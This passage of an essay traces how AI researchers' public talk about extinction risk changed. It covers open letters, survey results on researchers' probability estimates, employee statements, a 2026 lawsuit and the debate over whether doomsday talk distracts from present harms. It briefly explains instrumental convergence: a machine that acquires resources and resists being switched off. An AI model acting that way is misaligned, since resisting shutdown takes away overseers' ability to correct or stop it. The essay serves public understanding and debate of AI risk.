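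Sceptics could sign the 2015 letter because it never mentioned extinction, and the Asilomar principles because they required only efforts in proportion to the risk. Nobody who put the risk at zero could honestly have signed the 2023 sentence. But it gave no probability, date or remedy, so someone who thought the chance was one in a hundred could sign it alongside someone who thought it was one in two.

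The Center explained in a short introduction that people could find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted the statement to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. The organisers evidently thought some pluralistic ignorance remained in 2023.

By October 2025 the debate had moved on to what should be done about the risk. That month the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did politicians and celebrities, but the heads of the largest AI companies did not. Many people who accept extinction as a proper subject would refuse to sign a call for a ban, so a missing name is much weaker evidence that someone rejects the subject than it was in 2023.

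In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow the whole field down deliberately. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

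Researchers can now also hear Good's intelligence explosion debated at a conference where they would be presenting their own work anyway. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest meetings, included a workshop on AI that recursively improves itself. Many researchers still reject the idea of an explosion.

### Speaking under one's own name

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on Twitter that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his posts and the replies.

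Several people who still worked at the companies publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic and previously at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, but found the pace of development terrifying. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, who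 co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

In 2014, Love's source refused to be named even when saying only that colleagues feared for their credibility. By 2026, Hubinger was willing to give a figure for human extinction under his own name while working for a company building the technology.

The people who replied to Coxon were not a representative sample, though. Several of them worked on safety, so worrying about catastrophe was part of their job. Someone at the same company who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had less reason to reply, and perhaps some reason not to.

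Coxon also claimed that some of the old concealment remained. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he had heard the same people express fear. Such direct testimony about preference falsification is rare, but it comes from one man who had just left in protest. His colleagues' replies mostly confirm that the fear was real, but they don't establish that senior people hid it. If Coxon is right, senior people in 2026 were toning down a warning, whereas Love's four roboticists had declined to talk at all.

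Some of those seniors were fairly open. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that racing forward whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow down alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

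On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they would prefer not to build superintelligence at all if it meant giving up human control of the future. They wanted the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would change over time, and that a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

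In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) thought it amounted to "saying there are no limits". He has a point, since a limit that rises whenever its authors feel confident may never stop them. But whether or not the proposal would work, it shows a change in what people in the field are willing to say publicly. In 2009 the AAAI's panel wanted to tell the public that a loss of control was unlikely, and by 2026 the leaders of a major AI company were telling the public that they had to prevent one.

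### Warnings as evidence in court

Such candour can be used against companies in lawsuits. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the plaintiffs cited documented cyberattacks and the companies' own acknowledgements that their technology might someday destroy humanity. They complained that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all".

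Researchers once feared that talk of catastrophe would make them look foolish. Company lawyers now have a different reason to discourage it, because a plaintiff can quote an executive's warning as an admission. It is too early to tell whether the suit will make anyone more careful. Altman and Brockman published their proposal eighteen days after the nonprofits filed the suit.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

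AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has three times surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, using mostly the same questions. For one question, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

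| Year of survey | Number who replied | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The median is the middle answer, so half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or more. It did not change in seven years, although *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that in the last of those years the date by which researchers gave such machines an even chance moved up from 2060 to 2047. The average fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013, and the most-cited researchers in their sample gave an average of 8 per cent. The samples and definitions differ, but these figures do not show researchers growing steadily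 more frightened.

Support for safety research did grow, and nearly all of the growth came before the 2022 survey, which AI Impacts completed some months before ChatGPT's release. So between 2016 and 2022 many researchers seem to have decided that the danger deserved more work, but not that it was more likely. But AI Impacts defines safety research broadly enough to include making models easier to understand, which many people want for other reasons.

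Respondents had to assume that the machine existed, so the 2023 survey also asked 1,321 people more directly what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was again 5 per cent, but the average was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers.

Another 661 people answered a narrower version, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Every catastrophe that fits the narrower wording also fits the broader one, so the narrower version cannot be more probable. Yet its median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader version. Mentioning a loss of control apparently made people think of it and give higher estimates. The same thing had happened in 2022.

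Grace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of the odds of other rare events. A figure of 5 per cent is therefore closer to "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" than to a measurement, and it shouldn't be used to calculate expected deaths.

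Several AI researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Dietterich, the former AAAI president, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that asking people to assume the machine would exist made almost any answer look alarming. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because it did not specify how the extinction would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who promote concern about existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics specialist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

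Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey. She said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct.

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption is fair for the question with five outcomes, but not for the direct question, which doesn't make that assumption and produced the same median. Van Erven's complaint applies to both questions, because a respondent who imagines a stolen bioweapon recipe and one who imagines a machine rebellion may each write 5 per cent while estimating different risks.

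With a response rate of 15 per cent, the results could also be heavily skewed if worried people were keener to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave extinction or disempowerment an average probability of 50.5 per cent before the discussion started. To avoid attracting such a crowd, AI Impacts described its survey only vaguely in the invitations and offered $50. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found no large effect, but people who had thought more about the risks did give higher numbers.

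In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of the researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers seem to think both that the danger is real enough to work on and that most people who worry about it are confused. Researchers who hold both views might well still turn down an interview about a robot apocalypse.

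Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who estimates a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Agreement that the risk matters has evidently spread further than knowledge of the reasons for it. Of the 111 experts surveyed for the paper, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point that even a machine built to calculate pi would try to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

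The figures above are all from before 2026, and opinion may have moved since. When the 2023 survey asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, about 35 per cent chose a slower pace than the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent were in favour. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) described a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The 2023 answers were almost evenly split, while the two later surveys lean towards slowing down. But the three surveys used different questions and samples, so they don't establish a trend.

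### What worries researchers most

Unlike AI Impacts, the team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam read and sorted the 3,718 answers, mostly by hand.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
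| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

More researchers named hype as their greatest worry than named existential risk. One person who worried about malicious use added that a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was not the problem.

The categories are narrow, which makes the figure for existential risk look smaller than it might. Karanam counted worries about controlling advanced AI, "disempowerment" and "advanced AI" separately. Together the four categories come to about 10 per cent, if nobody is in more than one. But worries about how people use AI are also spread over several categories, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of those. However the answers are grouped, worries about how people use AI are much more common than worries about AI escaping human control.

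This result is compatible with that of AI Impacts, whose typical respondent gave extinction a one-in-twenty chance, because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher might think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction within the next century and be certain that fake videos are misleading voters this year. She would write 5 per cent if asked for a probability of extinction, but may well write "fake videos" if asked what worries her most. AI Impacts also raised the idea of extinction with people who might not have thought of it, whereas the London team waited to see whether anyone brought it up.

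The AI Impacts survey contains evidence for this explanation. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79 per cent said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. A separate set of questions summarised Russell's argument that an advanced machine gives you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Fifty-four per cent called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

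Ng would probably have been comfortable with that last answer. Karanam thinks the language of existential risk has moved from a niche ideology to a mainstream way of thinking about AI, while remaining a small part of researchers' worries.

### Two AAAI panels

In 2025 the AAAI published the report of another presidential panel on the future of AI, chaired by Francesca Rossi. Horvitz, Selman and Tambe served on it, as they had in 2009. Russell, Brooks, Etzioni and Kambhampati were also members, and had disagreed for much of the previous decade about whether machine catastrophe was worth worrying about.

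Rossi's panel covered seventeen topics, including AGI and the ethics and safety of AI, and its poll of the field drew 475 responses. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy per cent opposed halting work aimed at AGI until researchers had a way to control such systems fully.

Most respondents in 2025 were therefore about as doubtful of a sudden breakthrough as the 2009 panel had been, and they wanted research to continue. But the field's main professional society now thought it reasonable to ask its own community whether research should stop, whereas in 2009 the corresponding question had been how to calm people outside the field.

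### The missing roboticists

There is very little evidence about roboticists in particular. AI Impacts recruited its 2023 survey participants from six venues, none of them a robotics conference, so roboticists could take part only if they also published in general AI or machine learning. Karanam does not separate roboticists' answers from everyone else's. The employees who spoke out in September 2026 worked for companies best known for language models.

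Robot makers' joint public positions have been about weapons. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and asked others to do the same. Roboticists had also signed the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. Nobody seems to have surveyed roboticists on whether they share Brooks's long timescale or would now agree to an interview with Love.

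### The charge that doomsday talk distracts

Some critics think researchers were right to avoid the subject, and that the new openness has done damage. Ryan Calo, the law professor in Love's 2014 article, argued in a 2017 primer on AI policy that giving an "AI apocalypse" disproportionate attention and resources could distract policymakers from more immediate harms and discourage investment in research on what AI was already doing to society.

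*Nature* took up the argument in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In an extract reproduced by the AI Now Institute, the editorial made two further criticisms. It argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also argued that doomsday talk lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, who directs the institute, told *Nature* that this group's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

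*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) sets out the grievances between researchers who study AI's social harms, such as bias and discrimination, and those who worry about extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study social harms objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and ignored damage the industry was already causing. Some of them had suffered professionally for raising such problems inside companies, then watched the same companies declare their concern about extinction. They also thought that researchers focused on extinction were taking the funding and students, which those researchers dispute.

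A participant interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* gave a subtler version of the complaint. In the participant's view, Tegmark and Bostrom's wonderful stories about how an AGI might go wrong make the subject easy to talk about, but "that doesn't necessarily mean" the greatest risk lies there.

Price, who had worried about reputation traps since 2012, replied to the editorial with *Big bang, low bar*. As the title suggests, he argued that the worse a possible catastrophe would be, the less probable it has to be before it deserves attention. He objected to the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that people should discuss "actual risks" instead. Calling only present harms "actual" assumes what is in dispute, since a risk is by definition something that has not happened yet.

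### What five headlines did to readers

The claim that fear of one danger reduces concern about another is partly psychological, so it can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

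The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction theory were right, their concern about immediate harms should have dropped. In the first experiment, the rating for those harms rose slightly. In the second, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

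This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but it covers only part of what the critics fear. The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics have in mind years of coverage. More importantly, a participant can give every risk a high rating, but a foundation that spends $10 million on one risk cannot spend that money on another, and a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for discrimination in hiring. Calo was writing about policymakers and research money, and an experiment on the public cannot show what happened to either.

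Governments did spend time on the subject. Price mentions discussions at the White House and in Downing Street in 2023, before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. To show that present harms received less attention or money as a result, someone would have to compare budgets and hearings from before and after 2023 and estimate what they would have been without the talk of catastrophe.

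Campaigners have nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction doesn't hold people's attention well enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Even so, a September 2026 poll found that most Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity (reported in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

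The November lawsuit does not fit the distraction theory well. Swenson describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups, which typically work on present harms. They used the companies' statements about destroying humanity to support their case, and Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline. At least for these groups, fear of extinction was an extra argument for restraining the companies now.

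The lawsuit also counts against the view that talk of extinction simply serves the industry, because it uses the companies' own words to argue for shutting them down. But the critics may be right that the industry benefits, since a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. Altman and Brockman described human control as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on it, so the same fear justifies their business and their proposal. They can be sincere and still profit from it. *Nature*'s complaint about who does the talking has held up best, because the people who proposed the limits in 2026, and the standard for measuring them, ran one of the companies that the limits would bind.

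### "Doomer"

A norm can reverse, so that the old opinion becomes the embarrassing one. There are signs that people on both sides of the argument over machine catastrophe now face negative consequences for their views.

"Doomer" is a common and usually derogatory word for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. Dietterich used it to dismiss a set of survey questions. Bristow and colleagues list other terms critics have used for concern about extinction, including "fetish", "pseudo-religious" and "fearmongering", and report complaints from people who say they have suffered socially and professionally for raising it in good faith. Hoes found that such people were not distracting the public, but she called their concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results. A blogger welcomed the finding in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* but called the phrase "totally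 inappropriate".

These labels resemble the ones critics used on Warwick, but they seem to have less force. His critics in 2000 could call him a buffoon partly because he had few eminent allies. A researcher called a doomer in 2026 can point to Hinton, who told the BBC that September that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. The researcher can also find a job at an institute or company where most colleagues share the worry.

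People who dismiss the danger can also face disapproval, at least in some places. Those who raise catastrophic risks complain that sceptics dismiss them without an argument, and sceptics are told that they are short-sighted or in denial. At a company where the head of alignment science publicly puts the chance of extinction above one in ten, a junior researcher who thinks the idea is silly may prefer not to say so. Wang remarked that her peers commonly share Coxon's view. They may honestly agree, or doubters may have learned to keep quiet, and an outsider cannot tell which.

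Outside those companies, it is hard to find anyone whose career was ruined by open scepticism. LeCun has said for years that the risk is effectively zero, and he remains one of the most famous people in the field. Brooks and Etzioni both ridiculed or disputed the warnings in print, and the AAAI still gave them seats on its 2025 panel. All three were already eminent, as Wiener and Moravec were when they wrote about machines taking over, and eminent people can usually disagree without harming their careers. Any penalty for either opinion would fall on postdocs and new employees. No survey of AI researchers seems to include a question about how saying what they think would affect their careers.
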